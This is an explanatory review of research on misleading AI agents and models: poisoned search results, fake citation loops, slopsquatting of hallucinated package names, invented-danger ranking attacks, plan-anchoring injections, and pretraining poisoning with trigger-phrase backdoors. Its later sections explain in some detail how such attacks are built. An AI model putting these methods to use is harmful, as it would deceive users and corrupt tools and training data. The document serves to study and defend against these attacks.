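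To simulate this, they placed a program between the agent and its tools that altered the results on the way back. The agents had to judge 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset. For each claim, the search tool returned ten passages, of which one, three or five contained false information written by Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers measured the drift rate:

drift rate = wrong verdicts / (all verdicts − abstentions)

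If an agent judges 100 claims, abstains on 20 and gets 32 wrong, its drift rate is 32/80, or 40%. The table shows the rates in percent. The last three rows come from a separate experiment on writing style.

| Search results | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false passages | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 10 false | 37.3 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 71.1 | 34.7 | 40.2 |
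| 3 in 10 false | 54.7 | 43.3 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| 5 in 10 false | 58.0 | 36.2 | 55.3 | 76.2 | 66.2 | 57.9 |
| Scholarly style | 46.7 | 26.7 | 37.3 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| News style | 58.7 | 40.7 | 51.3 | 71.4 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Rumour style | 38.7 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 56.9 | 36.7 | 36.9 |

A single false passage raised the overall rate from 7.9% to 40.2%. Two more added about 16 points, and another two added only 2 points. One planted passage may have outweighed nine genuine ones because the genuine passages often left the claim open, which would have made the planted passage the only direct answer. The measure excludes abstentions, so it doesn't show how often the agents could reach a verdict from genuine passages alone.

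All five models date from 2024. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with five false passages on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the average drift rate fell from 58.4% to 42.5%. They did not repeat the experiments on style.

The study shows that false tool results can mislead agents, but it doesn't measure how much more agents trust a text because it came from a tool. To measure that, the researchers would have had to also give the agents the same passages another way, such as in a message from the user.

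There is even less evidence on messages between agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that researchers have tested tool responses heavily but have largely neglected communication between agents. An attacker may not need to forge such a message. Suppose the brewery uses one agent for research and another for buying. The research agent reads the maker's promise about its pump and reports that the pump "needs no service for five years", without saying who promised it. To the buying agent, the maker's advertising claim then looks like the research agent's own finding.

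### News style and scholarly style

Zhan and colleagues tested the false passages in three styles. The scholarly version was formal and full of citations and statistics, the news version was neutral and factual, and the rumour version was informal and hedged. The news version misled every model the most, with an overall drift rate of 54.8%, against 42.4% for the scholarly version and 36.9% for the rumour version. The researchers had expected the scholarly version to work best.

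They suggest that training has taught models to distrust text that tries too hard to persuade, but not neutral statements. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The versions may also have differed in length or in how directly they addressed the claim. News style also has its own authority, because people associate it with professional reporting, and the paper's example news passage even cites unnamed "legal reviews". The experiment therefore doesn't compare authority with no authority.

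### Does hedging make true claims less credible?

Zhan and colleagues also tested minimal pairs, in which the same claim appeared once in cautious wording such as "results suggest" and once in confident wording such as "results prove". The two versions differed in length by no more than 5%. Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious and 6.8% when it was confident. For false claims, the error rates were 43.1% with cautious wording and 45.7% with confident wording, so cautious wording hardly helped agents detect them.

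Zhan and colleagues call this the "Punishment of Honesty" and warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by adding hedges to it. Good scientists routinely hedge, so the effect would matter a great deal if it held generally.

The sample is too small to establish that models misjudge true claims more often when the wording is cautious. Judging by the published error rates of 6.7% (one in 15) and 26.7% (four in 15), each model judged about 15 true claims. The five models together made roughly ten errors on cautious claims and five on confident ones. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 account for the whole increase, each with four errors on cautious claims and one on confident claims. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same error rate for both versions, and Qwen2.5 made its only error on a confident claim.

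The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the two versions led to different results. If all the pairs were complete, these totals imply at least seven such pairs, six of them with the error on the cautious version. Seven tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly one time in eight. Without Qwen2.5, which had many failed runs, the split would be six to none, and six tosses all land the same way one time in 32. But those six cases come from two models that judged the same few claims, so they may not be independent. The result is a good reason to run a larger test, but it doesn't support a general statement about how agents treat hedging.

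### References that cite one another

Zhan and colleagues also built traps out of fake academic papers. They added the fakes to a stored collection of 9,878 real papers and gave the agents tools to search the papers, open them and list their references. Each fake cited other fakes, and the citations eventually led back to the starting paper, so an agent could keep following them in a loop.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 entered a trap in about 95% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 75% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. After entering, agents spent on average a little over half of their retrieval steps on fake papers. Llama 3 entered in only 5.6% of runs, but it opened a paper and followed its references in just 8 of 450 runs and entered the trap in 7 of those 8, so its low rate doesn't show caution.

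Prestige made the traps more effective. Agents entered them 55.4% of the time when the fake papers claimed to come from leading journals or conferences, and 26.4% of the time when the venues were invented and the papers had obvious anomalies. An agent can open a paper without believing it, but in the published examples, both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 recommended a survey that doesn't exist, and Qwen2.5 repeated its false count of 450 citations.

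The experiment doesn't show whether the circular references made the fakes more convincing, since every fake had them. In the odds model, such references should add nothing, because whoever invents the claim can invent the citations too.

Zhan and colleagues argue that resisting false content and avoiding these traps are separate abilities, and that models good at one tend to be bad at the other. Their results for whole models don't support the second claim. Excluding Llama 3, which barely used the tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. The first claim has better support, because a statistical model trained on the results of one attack predicted those of the other only slightly better than chance.

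### When an agent stops checking

A convincing page can also make an agent search less. *Poisoning the Well*, a paper from Salesforce, which sells AI agents, describes a test of two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions require many searches. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer that another model had given and had gpt-oss-120B write an authoritative-sounding page supporting it.

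When the researchers inserted the page directly into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer to about 80% of the questions. The agents also made fewer searches and reported more confidence. According to Salesforce, they switched from looking for an answer to confirming the one they had found, and often kept it even when they found no support for it.

The researchers then put the planted pages into a collection of more than 100,000 ordinary documents and let the agents find them. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If a page still persuaded the model 80% of the time once found, the model found it for about 29% of the questions (0.229/0.8). Pages about single facts in the question, which an attacker could write without knowing the whole question, succeeded 18.5% of the time.

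The 80% figure comes from questions so hard that the larger model answered only about a fifth of them correctly without interference, so it usually had no good answer for the planted page to displace. The page also met every condition in the question, and it is often sensible to stop searching after finding such a page. The model's real fault was keeping the answer, and becoming more confident in it, after the checks had failed.

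Salesforce attributes the effect partly to the pages' authoritative tone, but it didn't test the same content in a plain or uncertain tone. A page that matched the question might have cut the search short just as well without sounding authoritative.

### Formal authority or plain text?

The medical study suggests that formal authority persuades models, while Zhan and colleagues found that plain news prose misleads them more than scholarly prose. These results conflict less than they seem to, because informal text was the least persuasive in both studies (Reddit posts in one, rumour in the other). The medical study didn't test plain news prose, so it can't show whether a hospital note would have been more persuasive.

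Scholarly prose may not have done better because models respond to whether a text fits its setting. A discharge note is the usual place for a treatment recommendation, but a paragraph packed with citations looks odd among search results about a new law. The tasks also differed, since the medical models read one document at a time, while the agents in the other study had ten passages that could contradict one another.

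The difference between stating who the source is and merely sounding like an expert may be more important. Schuster and colleagues told their models that a table came from a government agency, and the medical prompts said that a senior clinician had confirmed a claim. Both statements made models more likely to accept the claim. Zhan and colleagues changed only the writing style, as did Wan and colleagues, who found that adding scientific references made little difference. Wan and colleagues also saw no benefit from a more objective tone, which fits this distinction less well.

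If this explanation is right, an attacker would do better to put a trusted name above a plain statement than to imitate a journal article. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same false claim in plain and scholarly prose, each with and without a trusted name.

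## What does a model assume before it looks anything up, and how can that be exploited?

An agent's model has priors that affect both what the agent searches for and how it judges what it finds. These priors include factual beliefs, preferences among options and habits of behavior, and attackers exploit each in a different way.

Factual beliefs are the answers a model gives when it has no document to consult. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 short questions, mostly about the directors, authors and genres of creative works. GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52%. Many of the subjects were obscure, so the models would probably do better on everyday questions, but a model's priors clearly include many mistakes.

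A model may prefer some options over others that are equally good. Song and colleagues isolated a preference for certain shops by swapping web addresses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found another preference when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and a human rater's had a correlation of about 0.65, so both tended to rate the same applicants higher or lower than the human did. This doesn't prove the models wrong, because people can reasonably disagree about a résumé, but the models evidently shared a preference that the human raters didn't have.

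A model's habits, such as caution, helpfulness or sticking to a first plan, affect how it acts on its beliefs. In one of Jeripity Venkata's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a question and then read a sentence that contradicted its answer. By default, it adopted the sentence's answer 96% of the time, but it did so only 12% of the time when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge.

### Measuring a clash

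Researchers measure the conflict between a model's prior and a retrieved text by asking a question without a document, then again with a document whose answer they have altered. They count how often the model changes its answer. The first question has to come without the document because seeing the text may change what the model says. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) instead asks for the model's own answer with the text already visible, and acknowledges that this isn't a document-free answer.

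In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used the two-question method to test six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, fictitious or comical ones.

One of the paper's examples concerns the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o said 20 mg when it had no document. It corrected itself when the document said 30 mg, but the same deference led it to accept an overdose when an altered document said 45 mg. When the document said 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

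Wu and colleagues found that the models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their first answer, as measured by the probability they gave to the words of that answer. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that probability, the models followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. The models also followed the document less as the document's answer moved further from the original. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise reports that models kept to their own knowledge more often when the conflicting text was less plausible.

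Both patterns make sense. Someone who vaguely remembers a dose of 20 mg should find 45 mg easier to believe than 300 mg. But a modest lie can do more harm than an absurd one, because the model is less likely to reject a claim close to its prior.

### Giving up a right answer, keeping a wrong one

Wu and colleagues counted how often a model abandons a correct answer because the document is wrong, and how often it keeps a wrong answer although the document is right.

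| Model | Followed the document when only the model was right | Kept its own answer when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models, which newer ones have long since replaced, were much more likely to give up a correct answer than to keep a wrong one. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were equally unlikely to keep a wrong answer, so a test of that error alone wouldn't have shown that GPT-4o gave up correct answers more often than Llama 3 did.

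Making a model less likely to follow a wrong document can make it more likely to reject a correct one. Wu and colleagues tried a rule that compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for its usually higher confidence when it has a document, and kept the answer with the higher score. With this rule, GPT-4o wrongly followed the document in about 21% of the cases where only its own answer was right, down from 61%. But it wrongly kept its own answer in about 17% of the cases where only the document was right, up from 4%.

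Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the document is the one at fault. Let w be the share of clashes in which the document is wrong and the model right, and suppose the document is right in the rest. Counting only the two errors in the table, the rule helps when

0.21w + 0.17(1 − w) < 0.61w + 0.04(1 − w)

which holds when w is above about 0.25. The benchmark gives both kinds of clash equal weight, so the rule looks good there. An agent that mostly reads reliable pages about recent events would be better off without it.

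### When the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata repeated the two-question test on newer models, using a subject's Wikipedia page views as a proxy for the model's confidence. This assumes that models know famous subjects better. The document was a single false sentence, and the size of the alteration didn't vary systematically. Some trials presented the sentence alone, while others placed the model's own earlier answer before it in the conversation. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

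| Model | Obscure subject, sentence alone | Famous subject, sentence alone | Obscure subject, after answering | Famous subject, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% |

When the sentence appeared alone, fame made almost no difference except for Llama 4 Maverick. Once a model had given its own answer, fame made a large difference for every model except Gemini. Telling Claude or GPT-5.5 in the same message what it had said before had little effect, because the model's own words had to appear as an earlier turn in the conversation.

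These rates overstate how easily a web page would mislead an agent. The false sentence was in the user's message, so a model might reasonably have treated it as a correction. Many of the models' original answers were also wrong, so some switches replaced one mistake with another.

The order of events may help explain why earlier studies disagreed so much, and Jeripity Venkata also points to the quality of the altered text. In a 2021 study, Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in a passage, and the models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and the models followed them about 96% of the time. After a name swap, the rest of the passage still describes the original person, and a model could detect the mismatch. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test it by varying the quality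 of the text.

### New facts and false news

If every document in a test is false, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring them all. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) replaced the true answer in a passage with an invented one and told models to answer only from the passage. By its measure, GPT-4o-mini kept the original answer in 47.1% of cases, Qwen2.5-72B in 42.5%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B in 34.9%. The paper treats this as a weakness of larger models. They did fail to follow the instruction, but the answer they kept was true. The paper also counts an answer as soon as the model gives it an average probability above 5% per token, a low bar, so the models may not have produced the original answer that often.

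Facts that have changed since training are a better test of harmful stubbornness. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models that can search and open pages on 225 such facts, from medicines, finance, sport and other fields. For each fact, it asks the model whether a claim is accurate, sometimes with the current value and sometimes with the outdated one. A model that agrees with everything would accept both, so comparing the answers separates stale beliefs from agreeableness.

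Suspicion of unfamiliar claims doesn't solve the problem, because real news is unfamiliar too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) showed four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, single passages from real and invented news articles. The models called 92–100% of the invented passages fabricated, but also 20–68% of the genuine ones (46% overall). They could not check events after their training ended.

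In the odds model from the first section, a model's verdict of "fabricated" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2. If one passage in five is false, the odds that a given passage is false are 1/4. A verdict of "fabricated" doubles them to 1/2, a probability of one in three, so two-thirds of the passages the filter removed would be genuine news.

False news can also overwhelm a sound belief about how often something happens. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) asked a forecasting model whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025. The model's forecast was 15% with the ordinary news and 95% with five fabricated articles added. The odds rose from 0.15/0.85 to 0.95/0.05, a factor of about 108. If the model had treated the five articles as independent, each would have multiplied the odds by about 2.5, so no single article needed to be very convincing.

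The Tether case is extreme. The average shift toward the attacker's answer was 21.5 percentage points in the paper's test of a Qwen model with five fabricated articles per question. The forecaster also made bad errors without an attacker when genuine coverage suggested the wrong answer, so its underlying mistake was to treat almost any relevant news as strong evidence.

### Names that models invent

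An attacker can exploit a model's false belief that something exists. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that sounds plausible but that nobody has published. Almost anyone can register an unclaimed name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for agents or programmers to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

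In *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up again. The researchers took prompts that had produced invented package names and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% appeared in all ten answers and 39% never reappeared. An attacker could therefore find the recurring names by asking a model the same questions programmers ask. The 16 models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to current coding agents, which can also look a package up before installing it.

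Such a lookup works only until someone registers the name. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, demonstrated this in 2024 with "huggingface-cli", a package name that models kept inventing. He published a harmless, empty package under that name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. We can't tell from the count alone how many of those downloads came from AI advice. Lanyado also found the invented name in the installation instructions of a project by the Chinese company Alibaba, so people had started to pass on the mistake too.

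Models can also give wrong web addresses when they answer from memory. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 well-known brands. About two-thirds of the domains they gave belonged to the right company. Nearly 30% were unregistered, parked or inactive, and an attacker could have bought some of them to set up a false login page. An agent that searches for the login page could avoid these errors, but it would then depend on the search results.

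### Turning caution against the user

An attacker can exploit a model's caution even when the model starts with no false belief. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (October 2026) describes an on-policy attack in which planted web pages call an invented substance harmful. The seller truthfully states that a product is free of the substance, and an agent that looks it up may then favour the only product advertised that way.

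The attack needs an invented substance because a model has priors about real ones. A model wouldn't accept that a familiar, harmless ingredient was dangerous, and few sellers would mention that their face cream contains no mercury. The attack then relies on openness to new information, caution about harm and readiness to give a clear recommendation, all of which developers want in a model.

The researchers tested the attack in three steps. They first put the planted text directly into the context, then checked whether agents would look up the invented term themselves, and finally returned the text as a search result. Eight commercial models ranked seven-item lists of supplements, beauty products, jobs or holiday rentals. The table shows how often the attacker's item reached the top two when it started in the middle of the list, averaged over the models. A random ranking would put it in the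 top two 29% of the time.

| Type of listing | Seller's claim alone | Planted text as a search result | Planted text in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Jobs | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |

The last column gives an upper bound, because an outside seller can't normally write in the user's message. The averages for search results also don't show the large differences between models. Planted results steered Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in most of the four domains. With GPT 5.4, Grok 4.3, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the attacker's item generally did no better than without the attack, and sometimes did worse. Claude models also consistently looked up the invented terms, and stronger models searched more than weaker ones from the same developer. More reasoning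 effort generally provided no protection.

GPT 5.4 may have resisted the trick largely without detecting it. It usually didn't mention the claim when explaining its rankings, and sometimes dismissed the sentence as confusing product copy. For rentals, several models misread the claim as a disadvantage because the invented term sounded like a protection for tenants.

When the researchers asked directly whether the planted text was genuine, seven of the eight models called it fake in 98–100% of trials. But when the text came from a search, even Claude Opus 4.8, which noticed the manipulation most often, identified it in at most 10% of its explanations. In one case, it called the text fabricated and still promoted the product. In another, it noted that none of the seven products contained the substance, but still counted the attacker's explicit guarantee of this as an advantage.

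This isn't as irrational as it looks. If p is the probability that the danger is real, H the harm it would cause and d the value that the user loses by choosing the attacker's product, a cautious agent should choose that product whenever

p × H > d

Suppose an agent reads a warning that the better of two products could cause £1,000 of harm, and that product is otherwise worth only £5 more than the other. If the agent compares expected values, it will reject the better product whenever it thinks the probability of harm is above 0.5%. It can therefore be 99% sure that the warning is fake and still act on it. Its mistake is to assign such a high probability to a danger that any seller can easily invent.

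A model that distrusted every unfamiliar term would also reject real new ones. The researchers asked the models to rate how real terms seemed, then compared the ratings of invented terms with those of real terms that first appeared in 2026. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would rate the real term higher only about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the real terms were long established, every model scored at least 98%. As with false news, models that are suspicious of the invented substance are also suspicious of real discoveries.

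The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work on the live web. The search tool was simulated and always returned the planted text, so no real search engine had to find a planted page. In the test of whether agents would search, the prompt also told them to take whatever steps they needed to be confident about the ingredients or conditions, which encouraged them to look up the term.

### Sticking to a first plan

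Agents often form a plan before they have much evidence, then revise it as their tools return results. This should protect them from a misleading document, because later results can expose the error. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most of this protection comes from the first round of results (*Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*).

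They ran agents built on GPT-5.1 through 112 tasks in 16 fields, such as reviewing a loan application. Material from an interested party, which in some of the attacks contained instructions, pushed the agent's plan toward a particular outcome, while the tools could provide evidence against it. The first round of feedback corrected 46% of the misdirected plans. The second corrected 13% of those that remained, and the third corrected 7% of the rest. The share that survived all three rounds was therefore

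0.54 × 0.87 × 0.93 ≈ 0.44

The falling rates could mean that the first round corrected the easy cases and left the hard ones. To test this, Zang and colleagues forced the misdirection to survive the first round and then let the agent continue normally. The attacks' final success rate rose by 29.9 percentage points. The first round would otherwise have corrected 46% of the plans, so later feedback caught only about a third of these easier cases (16 of 46 points). The hard cases therefore explain part of the decline, but later feedback also seems weaker.

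The attacks succeed partly because the agent keeps a record of its own earlier work. They succeeded in 43.5% of cases when the agent kept its full history and in 30.7% when it kept only the task and the latest round. Replacing earlier statements that supported the attacker's outcome with neutral ones lowered the rate to 27.2%. This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted contradiction more when their own answer appeared earlier in the conversation. This resistance protected some correct answers in that study, but in these attacks it preserved an error that somebody else had introduced.

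When the researchers wrote the initial plan themselves, attacks succeeded more often with a mildly biased plan (45.1% of cases) than with a strongly biased one (37.4%) or a neutral one (17.3%). The mildly biased plan still included the criteria the task required, so less of it looked wrong. For the brewery, a plan that checks price, power and servicing but starts from the maker's five-year promise might be harder to correct than one that ignores servicing.

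### When models make the same mistake

An attacker who exploits a prior gains much more if many models share it. Kim and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

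When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. On Helm, the study's regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions both got wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on more than 99.8% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

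Part of this agreement may not come from shared priors. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people answering independently would also agree more often than chance. If an answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on the correct answer and the test will count it as a shared error. Such cases could make up a larger share of the apparent errors of the most accurate models, which make few real ones. Agreement on exam questions is therefore only indirect evidence that the same attack would fool two agents.

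Shared errors make it less useful to check an answer by asking a second model. If two models both get a four-option question wrong and choose among the wrong answers at random, they will disagree two-thirds of the time, which shows the user that at least one of them is wrong. At the average Helm rate, they disagree only 40% of the time, and for the more accurate pair only 26%. When they agree, the second opinion makes the user more confident in the wrong answer.

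Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% would have received none (0.75²⁰). The firms all used the same job description, so some applicants may have been unsuitable for all of them. But anyone who learned what the models had in common could tailor a résumé to appeal to many firms at once.

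Zang and colleagues' study of first plans provides more direct evidence that one attack can work on many systems. They tested their attack on six agent designs and five models. It succeeded in 76.1% of cases when the attacker could query the target a limited number of times and see summaries of its plans. It still succeeded in 72.0% when the attacker could only practise on a stand-in system, so an attacker evidently didn't need to know much about the particular agent.

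Other weaknesses affect fewer models. The invented substance that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the seller little benefit when GPT 5.4 ranked the products. For supplements, it could even push a product out of GPT 5.4's top two.

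## Can an attacker change what a model or its memory assumes?

An attacker can try to plant a new assumption instead of exploiting one that a model already has. A planted assumption can last in the model's weights, which absorb it from training data, or in an agent's long-term memory, where the agent saves notes in one session and reads them in another. The table compares both with a page that an agent finds in a live search.

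| | Page in a live search | Agent's long-term memory | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access the attacker needs** | Publish or edit a page that the agent retrieves | Send text to an agent that saves what it reads, or share a memory with the victim | Publish text that a developer later collects for training |
| **Delay** | Until the search engine indexes the page | Until the next task on the same subject | Often months, until the developer releases a newly trained model |
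| **Reach** | Anyone whose agent finds the page | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Everyone who uses the model |
| **Removal** | Delete the page or outrank it | Delete the note, once somebody notices it | Train the model further, with uncertain results |

### About 250 documents

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text using a huge collection of it, much of it from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that collection, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

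They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of clean text was about 20 tokens per parameter, but some of the smaller models received half or twice that. Each model's training data also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered among the clean ones. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

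Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant visible damage. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work.

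The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

Getting 250 documents onto the web is easy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training collection, which is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model. However, Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so the documents never had to pass a developer's filter. A filter should easily catch a page that ends in random tokens.

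### A malfunction or a belief?

Making a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase is probably easier than giving it a false belief. Ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, so no amount of clean text teaches the model a different response to it. Text that teaches a false belief has to compete with all the other training text on the subject.

Suppose an attacker publishes 250 pages claiming that a brand's pumps never need a service. If 100,000 other pages discuss servicing those pumps, the planted pages make up only 0.25% of the total. If only 50 other pages discuss it, the planted pages make up 83%. A fixed number of documents might therefore be enough to change what a model assumes about an obscure subject but not a well-known one. The gibberish experiment didn't test this, because nothing in it contradicted the poisoned documents.

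A planted belief would also be more useful to an attacker because it would affect answers to ordinary questions without a trigger, and because a fluent false article is much harder to filter than random tokens.

Either kind of poison has to survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, and call earlier findings inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) lists their work among studies showing that poison survives such training, a stronger claim than they make. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

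*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines whether poisoned pretraining data can make an agent take a harmful action even after the full course of agent training. This matters more for agents than what chatbots write, which is all that earlier pretraining studies measured. But such a backdoor would still be a hidden behaviour, and it could exist in a model whose general beliefs are sound.

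Preferences are closer to what a pump maker would want to change. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests whether planted text can change them. The researchers add text favouring one of two competing entities to the pretraining data, then train the model on instructions that contain no poison. Finally, they check whether the model gives a sentence favouring that entity a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. One version of the planted text looks like a chat transcript, and another leaves out the chat labels and looks more like ordinary web text.

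The poison makes up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. In training data as large as Souly and colleagues used for their biggest model, the lowest rate would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as their 250 documents contain. Success at that rate therefore wouldn't show that 250 documents can plant a preference.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) tests how a model's factual beliefs change when its pretraining continues on false statements. In one example, this training changed a model's answer from "puck" to "ball", both on a direct question and in a true-or-false format. Beliefs changed in sudden steps, and those about concrete, common facts shifted more than those about specialised or dated ones.

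This counts against the simple argument about competition, under which well-known facts should be the hardest to change. But the model was trained on the false statements after ordinary pretraining, when the clean text had already had its effect. In the "full poisoning" condition, the model's preference visibly shifted after only about 100,000 tokens. Someone who posts articles on the web can't normally concentrate false text at the end of training like this. The risk would be greater for a developer who regularly updates a model on recent web pages about a narrow subject.

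### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models through mass publication. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than producing its own. Few people seem to read it. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

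Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspect that Russian networks publish propaganda online for AI models to read. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they call the tactic "LLM grooming" but describe the intent only as potential.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit that seemed to show the tactic working. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

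Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*). On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. How often answers linked to these sites depended on the type of question.

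| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Detailed claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming should have produced Pravda links for all kinds of questions. They attribute the links to data voids, where the chatbots' searches found little else, because the links appeared only for narrow questions. Most of the 34 answers didn't endorse the false claim, and only four used a Pravda link to support it. But about a third of the others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

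The pattern in the links is good evidence about search but weak evidence about the weights, because a model that learned a false claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda, so data voids on Pravda's topics don't obviously explain most of the false answers. Those answers could come from other websites, the weights or a guess, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model made them up. Planted training text should also have the most effect on obscure subjects, where there is the least other text to compete with it, so data voids and planted training text both predict more false answers to narrow questions.

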